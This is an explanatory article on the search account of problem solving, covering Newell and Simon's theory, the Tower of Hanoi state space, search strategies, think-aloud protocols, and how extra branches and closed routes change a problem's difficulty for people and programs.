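# Problem Solving as Search, and Why Added Branches Make Problems Harder for People and Machines

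## What does it mean to treat problem solving as search?

In cognitive science, the search account describes problem solving as looking for a sequence of permitted moves that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. The account goes back to Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who in the 1950s were trying to make a computer do things that people find difficult. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, argued that a computer program can be a theory of how a person solves a problem, because it specifies every step between the question and the answer. Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs and found them for 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. Newell and Simon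 developed the idea at length in their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972). Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, wrote that the book's basic conception still framed research in the field.

### The Tower of Hanoi as a map

The Tower of Hanoi, which the French mathematician Édouard Lucas posed in 1883, is small enough to show the whole vocabulary at work. Three pegs, A, B and C, stand in a row. Three disks of different sizes sit on peg A, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to get all three onto peg C, and the rules are these:

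- Move one disk at a time.
- Take only the top disk of a pile, and put it on top of another pile or on an empty peg.
- Never put a disk on a smaller one.

A state is one complete situation in a problem, which here means one arrangement of the disks. Three letters are enough to write it down, giving the pegs of the large, medium and small disk in that order. The start is AAA. In ABB the large disk is on peg A and the other two are on B. Nobody needs to record the order within a pile, because the third rule allows only one. Each disk can therefore be on any of three pegs whatever the others are doing, and that makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. The goal is the state the solver wants to reach, in this case CCC. (Some problems have several goal states. In chess, any checkmate will do.)

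An operator is a permitted move that turns one state into another. Anderson describes an operator by what must be true before it applies and by what it changes. In the Tower of Hanoi, a disk can move only if it is on top of its peg and smaller than any disk on the destination peg. The move changes that disk's position and leaves the other two where they were.

The search space is all the states a solver can reach from the start, together with the moves between them. It can be drawn as a map, with a dot for each state and a line for each move. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (Adams, Cassim and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the map for n disks as 3ⁿ dots and 3(3ⁿ − 1)/2 lines, which is 27 dots and 39 lines for three disks. The three-disk map is a triangle with AAA, BBB and CCC at the corners. It is made up of three smaller triangles of nine dots each, one for each position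 of the large disk. Only three lines connect the smaller triangles, because the large disk can move only when the other two disks are both on the peg it is neither leaving nor moving to.

The branching factor is the average number of moves available in a state. In 24 of the 27 states, the solver has three moves. Two of them take the small disk to either of the other pegs. The third is between the two pegs that do not hold the small disk, where the smaller top disk can move onto the larger one or onto an empty peg. At the three corners, both of those pegs are empty, so only the two small-disk moves remain. The average is about 2.9. The real choice is narrower because the solver can undo any move, so one of the options always leads back to the previous state.

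Depth is the number of moves on the shortest path from start to goal. Here it is seven:

AAA → AAC → ABC → ABB → CBB → CBA → CCA → CCC

The reason is that the large disk cannot go from A to C until the other two are both on B. Moving those two takes three moves, moving the large disk takes one, and moving the two back on top of it takes another three. The same reasoning gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. The shortest route is also unique, and *The group of symmetries of the Tower of Hanoi graph* (2008) relies on the fact that this is true between any two states with all the disks on one peg.

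A dead end is a branch from which the solver cannot reach the goal without going back. The Tower has none. Even BBB, the most out-of-the-way corner, has two lines, so a solver who enters by one can leave by the other. If the move between BBB and BBC were banned, BBB would become a dead end, because the only way out would be the way in. Other puzzles have dead ends under their ordinary rules. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2015) reproduces the map of a river-crossing puzzle in which five missionaries and five cannibals share a boat for three, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on either bank or in the boat. The quickest solution takes eleven crossings, but one branch of the map leads to a dead end, where the party must undo its last crossings.

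### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Suppose the solver has no idea which moves are promising. Two procedures are still sure to search this map properly, provided the solver is patient and keeps good notes. (The rules of thumb by which a solver does better than this are called heuristics.)

Breadth-first search works outward in layers. The solver lists the start, AAA, then every state one move away, then every new state one move away from those, and so on until it reaches the goal. On the three-disk Tower, the layers after the start contain 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 4 and 8 states, which together with the start make up all 27. The goal, CCC, is in the last layer because no state is farther from AAA, so the solver lists nineteen states before it gets to that layer.

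This order of search guarantees that the first solution found is also a shortest one, because every six-move path comes up before any seven-move path. The drawback is memory, since the goal may lie beyond any state in the outermost layer and the solver has to store them all. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in the chapter *Uninformed Search Strategies* of Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, show that if the branching factor is b and the next path in line is n moves long, at least bⁿ⁻¹ paths are waiting to be explored. With b = 3 and n = 7 that is 729 paths, far more than the Tower has states, because many paths lead to the same state. A solver who crosses out repeats never has to store more than 27 entries, but that limit is low because this map is small and has many loops.

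Depth-first search follows a single path as far as it goes. The solver takes the first untried move from each state until it reaches one with nothing left to try, then backs up to the most recent state that still has an untried move and takes that one. The notes can be much shorter, since they need to contain only the current path and the untried options along it. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents gives the maximum number of such options as k(b − 1) for a path of k moves with b choices each, which is fourteen for seven moves with three choices each.

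These savings have drawbacks too. On a map with loops, a careless depth-first solver may never finish, because it can keep moving the small disk from A to B to C and back to A. The usual fix is to refuse any state already on the current path, but the solution may still be poor. A solver who always prefers moves between neighboring pegs and never revisits a state will reach CCC without backing up, but will pass through all 27 states, taking 26 moves when seven would have been enough.

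### Search space and problem space

Simon and Newell (1971), in *Human Problem Solving: The State of the Theory in 1970*, distinguished the task environment from the problem space. The task environment is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, and it corresponds to the search space. The problem space is the solver's own partial representation of the states, the moves and the goal.

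The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Reed uses "problem space" for the map of legal moves and "search space" for the moves a solver considers, which is nearly the reverse. Anderson labels a drawing of all 27 states of the Tower of Hanoi "problem space", then explains that, in Newell and Simon's view, nobody holds the whole space in memory. Solvers generate parts of it as they need them, by moving the disks or imagining the moves.

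A solver's problem space can differ from the search space in several ways. Suppose two people attempt the Tower, so the search space is the same for both. One misreads the rules and believes that a disk may move only to the next peg along. This person's problem space has the same 27 states, but they lie on a single line from AAA to CCC, with no choices to make and 26 moves to get through. This is the long route that the unlucky depth-first solver takes. The other person has seen the trick with the large disk and may think in only three steps: move the pile of two to B, the large disk to C, and the pile of two to C.

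Simon and Newell give a more extreme example. A tennis club holds a knockout tournament with 109 entrants and wants to know the smallest number of matches it needs. A solver who pictures every possible draw has far too many to search, but one who notices that each match eliminates one player sees at once that the answer is 108 for any draw, without searching. The distinction matters because two problems with identical search spaces can differ greatly in difficulty when people represent them differently.

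Solvers can also be machines. The kind that now gets the most attention is the language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions in writing. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers.

A researcher can give such a model the rules of the Tower in words, ask for a list of moves, and check each one against the map. The trace looks like a record of the search itself, as does the transcript of a person thinking aloud over a puzzle for a psychologist. But as Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958, thinking aloud is behavior, just as circling an answer on a test is, and what one may infer from it about the processes inside the subject or the machine is a separate question.

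### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

The Tower is an unusually tidy problem, and an obvious worry is that an account made for tidy problems has little to do with the rest of life. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, took up the worry directly. He thought a formal definition of a well-structured problem impossible and offered six marks instead, which a problem may have to a greater or lesser extent:

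1. There is a definite test for a proposed solution, and a mechanical way of applying it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the start, the goal and every state the solver may reach or consider along the way.
3. That space can also represent the legal moves, and any illegal ones the solver may want to consider.
4. It, or another such space, can represent anything the solver might come to know about the problem.
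5. If the problem involves acting on the physical world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The Tower passes easily, but surprisingly few other problems in Simon's paper do. Even finding proofs in formal logic can fail the fourth mark, because a person may prove a theorem using an analogy or a truth table that was not in the original problem space. Chess has a best move in principle, but no player can compute it in practice, so players maximize a rough estimate of how good a position is. The opponent's replies also keep changing the problem. Simon concluded that chess may count as well structured over a single move but is ill structured over a whole game. Size alone does not make a problem ill structured. Reed counts checkers as well structured, although the board allows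 some 500 billion billion arrangements and developing a program that never loses took hundreds of computers nearly two decades.

Simon placed an architect designing a house at the ill-structured end of the range of problems. No definite test shows when the design is right. The possible materials and forms have no fixed limit (his list includes ice and camel hides), and even a good scale model doesn't show how weather will affect the building. For example, nobody predicted that New York's air would change the color of the Seagram Building.

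Simon concluded from these cases that there is "no real boundary" between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Most problems start out ill structured and become well structured as someone prepares them for a solver.

That concession raises the objection that the real thinking may be over once somebody has chosen the problem space, and that the search that follows is routine. Simon and Newell replied that, if this were so, only the first chess problem in a series would be a problem at all, since the solver could reuse the same space for the rest. But people do not find the later ones trivial. This reply shows that search is real work, but not that it is the larger part of the work, and Simon granted in 1973 that much of the effort of problem solving goes into giving problems their structure.

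Reed returned to the question after four decades of further research, comparing puzzles, insight puzzles, classroom problems and design problems. He agreed with Simon that the same principles apply to all of them, but added that they apply differently as problems become less structured. He based this judgment on many separate studies, and no single experiment tests it. Psychologists who want to measure search also have a practical reason to keep using puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. With three disks, an experimenter can tell exactly how many moves a solver wasted and where, which isn't possible for designing a house because nobody can map all the possible designs.

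## How do people choose their next move, according to Newell and Simon?

Breadth-first and depth-first search both require patience and good notes. People tend to have little patience and keep few notes, and Newell and Simon built their theory around these limits. They held that a person can visit only a tiny part of most problem spaces, so the theory has to explain how the person chooses which part.

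### A slow processor with a small memory

Simon and Newell described the human mind as an information-processing system with a few fixed limits. It works serially, one step at a time, and each elementary step takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Short-term memory, which holds what the person is working with, has room for about seven symbols. Long-term memory is practically unlimited, but storing a new symbol there takes five or ten seconds. These numbers come from simple laboratory tasks, such as repeating a list right after hearing it. Part of the evidence for serial work came from puzzles, where no solver in the laboratory had ever seemed to search two separate parts of a problem at once.

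Records of people thinking aloud suggested that a solver reaches about ten new states of knowledge a minute, where a state of knowledge is what the solver knows about the problem at a given moment. At that rate, covering a space of 3,000 states would take five hours. Simon and Newell concluded that a space of even a few thousand states is effectively infinite for a person, and that people get through such spaces only by using heuristics.

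The small capacity of short-term memory limits how chess players search. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that every player he studied followed one line of moves, with hardly any branching, until it reached a position the player could judge. The player then went back to the position on the board and started on another line. It is more efficient to keep a list of all the promising positions found so far and always continue from the best one. A program called MATER searched for checkmates in this way and seemed to do a good deal better than the human method would. Simon and Newell argued that people don't do this because they cannot keep the list in short-term memory, and storing it in long-term memory would take too much time.

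### The Logic Theorist's selective search

The Logic Theorist was the first evidence that a slow, selective search could be enough. Its task was to derive a given expression from axioms and earlier theorems. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal but not which are useful, and there are far too many legal sequences to try them all. Newell and colleagues estimated that their best exhaustive method would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. Simon and Newell later wrote that the program typically explored a tree of about fifty branches for its harder proofs. The number of possibilities for a brute-force search was ten raised to a power in the hundreds or thousands.

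Two heuristics did much of the cutting. The program worked backward from the expression it had to prove, and it tried substitutions only in theorems with a similar form, which were about one in ten. Suppose the task is to prove "p implies p":

1. The program first looks for a known theorem that it can turn into the target by substituting one expression for another. It finds nothing similar enough.
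2. Next it looks for a theorem of the form "A implies the target", since proving A would then be enough. It finds one in which A is simply p. But p is not true in general, so this branch is a dead end.
3. Finally it looks for a chain of two implications. It already has "p implies (p or p)", so it needs only "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom, and the proof is complete.

About half of the program's 38 proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45. The time rose sharply with each extra step in the proof, perhaps exponentially, as one would expect when every step multiplies the branches to search. One proof was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* refused to publish an article that named the program as a co-author.

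This doesn't prove that people work the same way. Newell and colleagues wrote the program to prove theorems and did not fit it to human records. They knew the standard objection that two systems can give the same answers by different processes, and replied that nobody had specified any other mechanism that could do the job, apart from exhaustive search. They also pointed to resemblances between the program and people. For example, the program, like a student, could solve a problem it had previously failed to solve once it was given a hint. These were reasonable grounds for taking the theory seriously, but testing it directly required records of what people do between the question and the answer.

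### Hill climbing and means-ends analysis

The simplest heuristic that Simon and Newell discussed is hill climbing, which means always taking the move that makes the present state look most like the goal. A walker can reach a summit this way by always going uphill. The time it takes depends on how high and steep the hill is, not on how much land surrounds it. Likewise, the time a hill-climbing search takes doesn't depend on the size of the search space.

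The rule soon fails on the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. Suppose the solver judges progress by the number of disks on peg C. The first move, from AAA to AAC, puts the small disk there, and the second, to ABC, keeps it there. The solver now has three possible moves. One returns the medium disk to peg A, and the other two take the small disk off C, which looks like a loss. Yet the shortest solution continues with one of these two, from ABC to ABB. A necessary move like this, which seems to lead away from the goal, is called counterintuitive.

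Means-ends analysis copes with such moves because the solver can set up a new, temporary goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon made it the core of a program called the General Problem Solver, which kept the method separate from the facts of any particular task. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, a review of the theory and the research that followed it, sets the method out as a loop. Slightly simplified, it runs like this:

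1. Compare the present state with the goal. If there is no difference, stop.
2. Choose an operator that would reduce a difference.
3. Check whether anything prevents the operator from applying. If so, make removing the obstacle a subgoal and return to step 2.
4. If nothing does, make the move and return to whichever goal is still waiting.

To run the loop on the Tower of Hanoi, the solver also needs to know which difference to work on first. The usual rule is to start with the largest disk that is not yet on its final peg.

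| Current goal | Obstacle | What the solver does | State afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large disk to C | Medium disk is on top of it | Sets a subgoal: medium disk to B | AAA |
| Medium disk to B | Small disk is on top of it | Sets a subgoal: small disk to C | AAA |
| Small disk to C | None | Moves it | AAC |
| Medium disk to B | None | Moves it | ABC |
| Large disk to C | Small disk is on C | Sets a subgoal: small disk to B | ABC |
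| Small disk to B | None | Moves it | ABB |
| Large disk to C | None | Moves it | CBB |
| Medium disk to C | Small disk is on top of it | Sets a subgoal: small disk to A | CBB |
| Small disk to A | None | Moves it | CBA |
| Medium disk to C | None | Moves it | CCA |
| Small disk to C | None | Moves it | CCC |

The solver finishes in seven moves, the fewest possible. The step from ABC to ABB, where the hill climber got stuck, now counts as progress because the current goal is to get the small disk out of the way. But before the first move, the solver has to hold three goals in mind, one inside another. With five disks there are five goals, which is close to the limit of short-term memory.

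Means-ends analysis also does not specify what to do after a failure, which is why VanLehn calls it a way of proceeding. Simon and Newell found that when the present state stays in view, as it does when the disks are on a table, people nearly always continue from where they are and go back only when they are in serious trouble. By 1970 they no longer treated means-ends analysis as the whole theory, but as one case of a more general process in which solvers use information from a problem's structure to judge states and moves.

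### How a record of someone thinking aloud can test the theory

A person's moves alone don't show which method they are using. Ruiz and Newell describe a strategy with no goals, only two rules: never move the same disk twice in a row, and never return a disk to the peg it just came from. After the right first move, these rules produce exactly the seven moves in the table. Goldwater reports in the lecture notes *Cognitive Modeling* that in 1975 Simon distinguished four classes of strategy for the Tower, including some in which features that the solver can see trigger each move.

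Newell and Simon asked people to talk while they worked on a problem. The transcript is called a protocol. The researcher divides it into steps and draws a problem behavior graph, in which each node is a state of knowledge and each link is the operation that led to the next one. The researcher also marks returns to earlier states. The researcher then writes a program meant to solve the problem in the same way, runs it and compares its trace with the graph, node by node.

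In an example from VanLehn's review, a nine-year-old he calls Cathy had to get three men across a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. Large weighs 200 pounds, Medium 120 and Small 80. Cathy sent Medium and Small across, started to send Large, and stopped, saying, "I can't do it because someone has to sail the boat back." At this point in the matching simulation, the program has chosen the operator that takes Large across, found that the boat is on the wrong bank, and made returning it a subgoal. Small then sails back, which undoes part of Cathy's progress, and both she and the program reach the solution without backtracking.

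A harder case is the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and the solver learns at the start that D is 5. Nine digits remain for nine letters, so there are 9! = 362,880 ways to assign them. Somebody who tried five a minute without sleeping would need about fifty days to get through them all, or twenty-five on average to hit the right one. (Simon and Newell put it at a month.) Many people finish in ten minutes or less. They can do so because the columns restrict one another, and a good heuristic is to work on the most restricted column first:

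1. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over.
2. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O again. E must therefore be 0 or, with a 1 carried in, 9. T has already taken 0, so E is 9, and the column carries a 1 to the left.
3. In the leftmost column, 5 + G + 1 = R, so R is at least 7. The second column from the right gives L + L + 1, which is odd, so R is odd too. Since 9 has gone, R is 7 and G is 1.
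4. In the third column from the right, A + A and a possible carry must end in 9. That takes a carry, and A is 4.
5. The carry means that L + L + 1 is 17, so L is 8.
6. The digits 2, 3 and 6 remain for N, B and O. In the fourth column from the right, N + 7 = B + 10, which leaves N = 6 and B = 3, and so O = 2.

The solver never has to guess. Each digit is certain, so the solver can write it down in place of its letter and has hardly anything to remember. Simon and Newell reported that successful solvers all filled in the digits in roughly this order, and took this as evidence that people work serially with a small memory. This evidence is weak on its own, because the arithmetic determines much of the order. They acknowledged this, writing that people adapt to the task, so their behavior shows a great deal about the task and only a little about the person.

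The node-by-node comparison is a stricter test. *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies* (VanLehn, 1989) gives figures for one of Newell and Simon's solvers on a puzzle of this kind. The solver's graph had 267 nodes. The program reproduced 237 and generated 23 that were not in the graph, so Newell and Simon subtracted the extras and reported a fit of 214 out of 267, or 80 percent.

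VanLehn then applied the same measure to a woman learning to solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, whose protocol Yuichiro Anzai and Simon had published in 1979. She worked for 90 minutes without instruction and gave up her first attempt after eleven moves, having started the wrong way. She solved the puzzle on her second attempt. Then, unprompted, she set herself puzzles of one, two, three and four disks before returning to five. Almost all of her 130 moves were optimal, so any evidence of learning had to come from what she said.

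With one exception, her longer remarks came on every fourth move, starting with the first. VanLehn attributes this to simple rules that settle the moves in between. A solver who avoids moving the same disk twice running, makes any forced move, and puts the smallest disk on the second smallest whenever possible has a real choice only on every fourth move. Rules of this sort covered 95 of the 130 moves. On the others, the woman sometimes worked down a chain of subgoals, as in the table above. In a three-disk puzzle, where she called the largest disk 3, she decided that "3 will have to go to C first" and then that "2 will have to go to B", so she had to start by moving disk 1 to C.

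VanLehn's full model has ten rules. It accounts for 166 of 171 items (the solver's 130 moves and 41 spoken goals) and predicts two goals that she never mentioned, which gives a fit of 96 percent. That is impressive for one person, but it does not show how well the same rules would predict somebody else, because VanLehn wrote six of them after seeing what they needed to explain and chose this protocol partly because it was unusually clear.

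The study also casts doubt on the original theory's simplifying assumption that people learn little while solving a problem. VanLehn found eleven episodes in which the woman set her ordinary problem solving aside to work on her strategy. They lasted about 75 seconds on average, and together took up about fourteen of the ninety minutes. Several began when she got stuck, but others after a success.

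### What makes a problem hard

Simon and Newell wrote that the size of a problem space is "usually irrelevant" to how hard the problem is, and compared a good heuristic to knowing which small part of a haystack holds the needle. A combination lock is hard to open because its space has no structure, so trying one combination provides no information about the others. DONALD + GERALD has 362,880 possible assignments but is manageable because solving one column provides so much information about the next. In their account, difficulty depends on the structure of the space, how much of it the solver's heuristics can rule out, and how much the solver has to remember along the way.

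Their evidence from the Tower of Hanoi may seem to point the other way. They noted that adults find four disks a real challenge and five very difficult, and that most people can hardly solve larger versions until they discover the right heuristic. The spaces for four and five disks have only 81 and 243 states, and Simon and Newell concluded that people can tolerate very little trial and error, so a solver without a good heuristic fails even in a small space. But the example cannot separate the effect of size from other causes, because an extra disk also roughly doubles the number of moves and adds one more goal to remember.

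The Logic Theorist gives a cleaner comparison, since an experimenter can change what it has in memory and leave the rest alone. Each theorem in memory can be used in a proof but also adds to the search. With all the earlier theorems available, the program proved Theorem 2.12 of *Principia Mathematica* in about ten seconds. With only the axioms it failed, and with the axioms and one helpful theorem it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems in memory, because the program followed so many blind alleys, but only about 15 with just the axioms and Theorem 2.16. Extra options helped when one of them was a shortcut that the heuristics could find, and slowed the search when they looked promising but led nowhere.

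Critics complained that Simon and Newell had tested the theory closely on only three kinds of task (chess, logic proofs and cryptarithmetic) and that it does not explain where a problem space comes from. Anderson added that a person's choices vary from one attempt to the next and improve with practice. To account for this, he argued, Newell and Simon's framework needs a notion of strength, so that using a rule makes the solver more likely to choose it over others. The woman with the five disks illustrates his point. After she found the subgoal method, she seems to have tried to stop using one of her old rules, but VanLehn counted two occasions when she caught herself slipping back into it and four when she did not notice.

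## How much work does an extra branch or a closed route add?

Simon and Newell were describing solvers whose heuristics rule out most of a problem space when they called its size usually irrelevant. The work an extra branch adds is easiest to calculate for a solver who has no heuristics and tries everything.

### A solver who tries everything

Suppose that every state offers b moves, that each move leads to a new state, and that the goal lies d moves from the start. Such a space is a uniform tree. It has one state at the start, b states one move away, b² states two moves away, and so on up to bᵈ in the last layer. A breadth-first solver who is unlucky enough to reach the goal last visits

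1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1)

states. With two moves per state and a depth of four, that is 31. An experimenter can make the problem harder by adding a third move to every state, by closing the four-move route so that the shortest one left takes six moves, or by doing both.

| | Goal four moves away | Goal six moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Two moves per state | 31 | 127 |
| Three moves per state | 121 | 1,093 |

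Adding a third branch to the two-branch tree, or extending it from four moves to six, multiplies the work by about four. Making both changes multiplies it by 35. If the two effects simply multiplied, the increase would be about sixteenfold, to just under 500 states. Extending the two-branch tree from four moves to six adds layers of 32 and 64 states, 96 in all. In the three-branch tree, the same two layers hold 243 and 729 states, 972 in all. The third branch multiplies the number of states again at every layer, so it adds more work in a deeper tree.

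The goal will not always come last. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in the last layer, the average counts are 23.5, 95.5, 81 and 729, and the pattern is the same.

Search time grows quickly with the depth of the goal. Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, consider a computer that generates a million states a second on a tree with ten branches per state. It takes two minutes to find a goal at depth eight, thirteen days at depth twelve, and 350 years at depth sixteen.

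The formula overstates the work when different paths lead to the same state, as on the Tower of Hanoi's map. On a square grid with four moves from every point, there are about a trillion paths of twenty moves, but they pass through only about 800 different points.

### A solver who never goes back

If a solver picks the right move with probability p at each step and cannot recover from a mistake, the chance of reaching a goal d moves away is pᵈ. At p = 0.9, that is 0.9⁴ = 0.66 for four moves and 0.9⁶ = 0.53 for six. If an extra branch at every step lowers p to 0.8, the chances fall to 0.8⁴ = 0.41 and 0.8⁶ = 0.26.

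Closing the route lowers this solver's success rate by about 12 percentage points, adding the branch lowers it by 25, and doing both lowers it by 39, which is close to the sum. The two changes greatly amplify each other when measured by the number of states, but might show almost no interaction when measured by success rate, even though depth is an exponent in both formulas.

The model also assumes that every step is equally risky, which is rarely true of real problems. A solver who is certain of three moves and has a 0.66 chance of getting the fourth right has about the same overall success rate as one who has a 0.9 chance on each of the four. An extra branch lowers p only if the solver might take it, so an obviously useless move makes no difference to this solver, though it adds work for an exhaustive one.

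### Lookahead

We can't tell from the depth or the number of states how soon a solver can recognize the right move. For example, the chain S → P → Q → R → G has five states, with S as the start and G as the goal. The solution takes four moves, but the solver never has a choice to make.

Lookahead measures how far ahead the solver has to explore before the correct next move is settled. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used it to grade search problems for small neural networks. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, spell it out as a count of breadth-first rounds:

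1. In round one, list every state one move from the start. Label each with the first move that leads to it.
2. If the goal is on the list, or if every state on the list shares a first move, stop. The number of the round is the lookahead.
3. Otherwise, replace the list with the unvisited states one move farther on, carry the labels over, and return to step 2.

On the chain, the first list contains only P, so the lookahead is 1, and it would still be 1 if the chain were a thousand moves long. We then attach a wrong branch to S, a string of X states that ends in a dead end.

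| States in the wrong branch | Lists, round by round | Lookahead | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | 1 | 4 moves |
| 1 | P, X₁; then Q | 2 | 4 moves |
| 2 | P, X₁; then Q, X₂; then R | 3 | 4 moves |
| 3 | P, X₁; then Q, X₂; then R, X₃; then G | 4 | 4 moves |
| 10 | the same, with X₄ beside G | 4 | 4 moves |

If the solution takes d moves and the longest wrong branch has k states, the lookahead is the smaller of d and k + 1. Saparov and colleagues' formula also gives the length of the right path or the longest wrong path, whichever is shorter, though the result can differ by one depending on how one counts the ends of a path.

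Lookahead is different from size. The graph with three X states has only eight states, but its lookahead is 4, the same as the 31-state tree's. Lookahead also depends on which decision is being made. If the wrong branch leaves from Q instead of S, the lookahead at S goes back to 1, and the solver meets the difficulty two moves later.

Large random graphs can be easy by this measure. Saparov and colleagues found that a simple method of generating random graphs nearly always produced lookaheads of 1 or 2. The "hard" graphs in a popular test of language models have at least 26 points each, but Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that their average lookahead is at most about 1.8. To test language models on real search, Rameshkumar's group built graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, in which the wrong branches are about as long as the solution.

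### Four changes to a problem

"Adding alternatives" can mean adding short dead ends, long or tempting wrong branches, or a second solution, and each has a different effect. Closing the shortest route is a separate kind of change.

Short dead ends add few moves for a solver who can step back. Suppose each of S, P, Q and R gets a dead end one state long. The graph grows from five states to nine, and the lookahead is never more than 2. A solver who chooses at random and steps back after each mistake needs eight moves on average instead of four, and never more than twelve. But a solver who chooses at random and cannot step back reaches G only one time in sixteen. Some puzzles prevent stepping back. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. *Sokoban* (1999), a conference talk on the game, reports up to 144 moves per state and solutions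 of around 260 moves, and adds that irreversible moves lead to deadlocks.

Longer wrong branches add more work, especially near the start. In the 31-state tree, 26 states lie off the solution path. Fifteen of them are behind the wrong first move, and seven, three and one are behind the later wrong moves. So a depth-first solver who goes wrong at the start may have to search more than half of the states off the solution path before returning to it.

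Even a short branch can make a problem harder if it looks promising. Russell and Norvig give the example of a driver in Romania who wants to get from Iasi to Fagaras and always heads for the town closest to Fagaras in a straight line. The driver goes first to Neamt, which is a dead end, because the correct first stop, Vaslui, is farther from Fagaras than Iasi is. A driver who keeps no record of towns already visited will go back and forth between Iasi and Neamt forever. An exhaustive search would rule out this dead end immediately because it is only one town long.

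Closing the shortest route doesn't add any states. In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, suppose we forbid the large disk to move directly between pegs A and C. This deletes one of the map's 39 lines, between ABB and CBB, and keeps all 27 states. The large disk now has to go by way of B, which means moving the two smaller disks to C, then to A, then to C again. The shortest solution grows from seven moves to eleven:

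AAA → three moves → ACC → BCC → three moves → BAA → CAA → three moves → CCC

Closing the route adds little work for a breadth-first solver who crosses out repeats. This solver used to list 19 states before reaching the layer that contains CCC, and now lists 23. The change matters more to a solver who picks the right move nine times out of ten and never goes back, whose chance of success falls from 0.48 to 0.31. A solver who has memorized the seven-move solution can no longer use it. The fourfold increase in the first table depended on every new layer being full of new states. On a small map with loops, closing a route mainly makes the solution longer or rules out a familiar one.

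A second solution can make a problem easier. The last layer of the 31-state tree has 16 states. If one of them is the goal and the solver checks them in random order, it finds the goal after 8.5 checks on average. If two of them are goals, it finds the first after about 5.7. Permitting an extra move can also make a problem easier. The new move leaves every old solution intact, so it can never lengthen the shortest one, and Russell and Norvig point out that it may open a shortcut. The extra theorem that helped the Logic Theorist was a shortcut of this kind.

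### The branching that is left after pruning

A solver with heuristics skips many of the available moves, or discards them after a brief look. The effective branching factor estimates how many are left. If a solver generates N states and finds a solution d moves deep, it is the number b* for which

N + 1 = 1 + b* + (b*)² + … + (b*)ᵈ.

The effective branching factor, b*, is the branching factor of a uniform tree that would have taken the same amount of work to search. In Russell and Norvig's example, a search that used 52 states to find a solution five moves deep has a b* of 1.92.

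They also measured the effective branching factor on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame, with about three possible moves from each state. For solutions ten moves deep, a blind search generated 47,127 states on average, an effective branching factor of 2.79. A search guided by the total distance of the tiles from their proper places generated 39 states, an effective branching factor of 1.22.

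Those 39 states and the start make 40, which is also the size of a full tree with three moves per state and a depth of three. The heuristic can therefore be described as making the tree either narrower or shallower. Around 2000, Richard Korf and colleagues argued, contrary to earlier analyses, that a heuristic leaves the branching factor unchanged. "Serious Flaws in Korf et al.'s Analysis on Time Complexity of A*" (2008) objects that they had measured something else, namely how many times more states a search covers when its depth limit goes up by one. Unlike the effective branching factor, that ratio can exceed the number of moves per state. The effective branching factor is best treated as a summary of the work done, and it shows little about how the heuristic reduced that work.

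Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025), in *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, applied the measure to the Soma cube, a puzzle in which seven pieces form a three-by-three-by-three cube. It has 240 solutions, not counting rotations and reflections. From a sample of positions, they estimated an average of 29.28 possible moves per position, with fewer as the cube fills up. They then improved a simple depth-first program in steps, each modeled on something the physical pieces make easy.

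The basic program put pieces into random empty positions and backed up when it got stuck. Its effective branching factor was 9.52. When the program had to fill the cells in a fixed order, starting from a corner, the branching factor fell to 6.89. Because the formula raises this factor to the sixth power, the drop corresponds to a reduction from about 830,000 states to 125,000. The random program also tended to back up earlier, while the fixed-order program backed up mostly at the final piece.

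Two further improvements helped the most. One was pruning, which meant abandoning any position with a sealed-off gap of one or two small cubes, since every piece has at least three. The other was storing landmarks, which are partial assemblies that lead to many solutions, along with a list of assemblies that lead to none. The program could jump to a landmark and search from there. It had to find the landmarks beforehand, though, and storing more lengthened the preparation but shortened the search. A low effective branching factor can therefore reflect work that the solver did earlier.

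Kardeş and colleagues compare pruning to how chess masters dismiss weak moves, and landmarks to chunking, in which experts learn to treat a familiar group of pieces as one unit. They took these parallels from earlier research and ran no experiment on people. Their measurements show how much work each shortcut saves a program, but whether people use the same shortcuts on the Soma cube remains to be tested.

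### Why adding constraints makes problems harder and then easier

A constraint removes branches, which makes search easier, but it may also remove solutions, which makes search harder. Mammen and Hogg (1997), in *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty*, studied these effects in random puzzles with ten variables, each with three possible values. Each constraint forbids one pair of values, such as "variable 2 is red and variable 7 is blue". There are 405 possible constraints, and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to fill in the variables, however many constraints apply.

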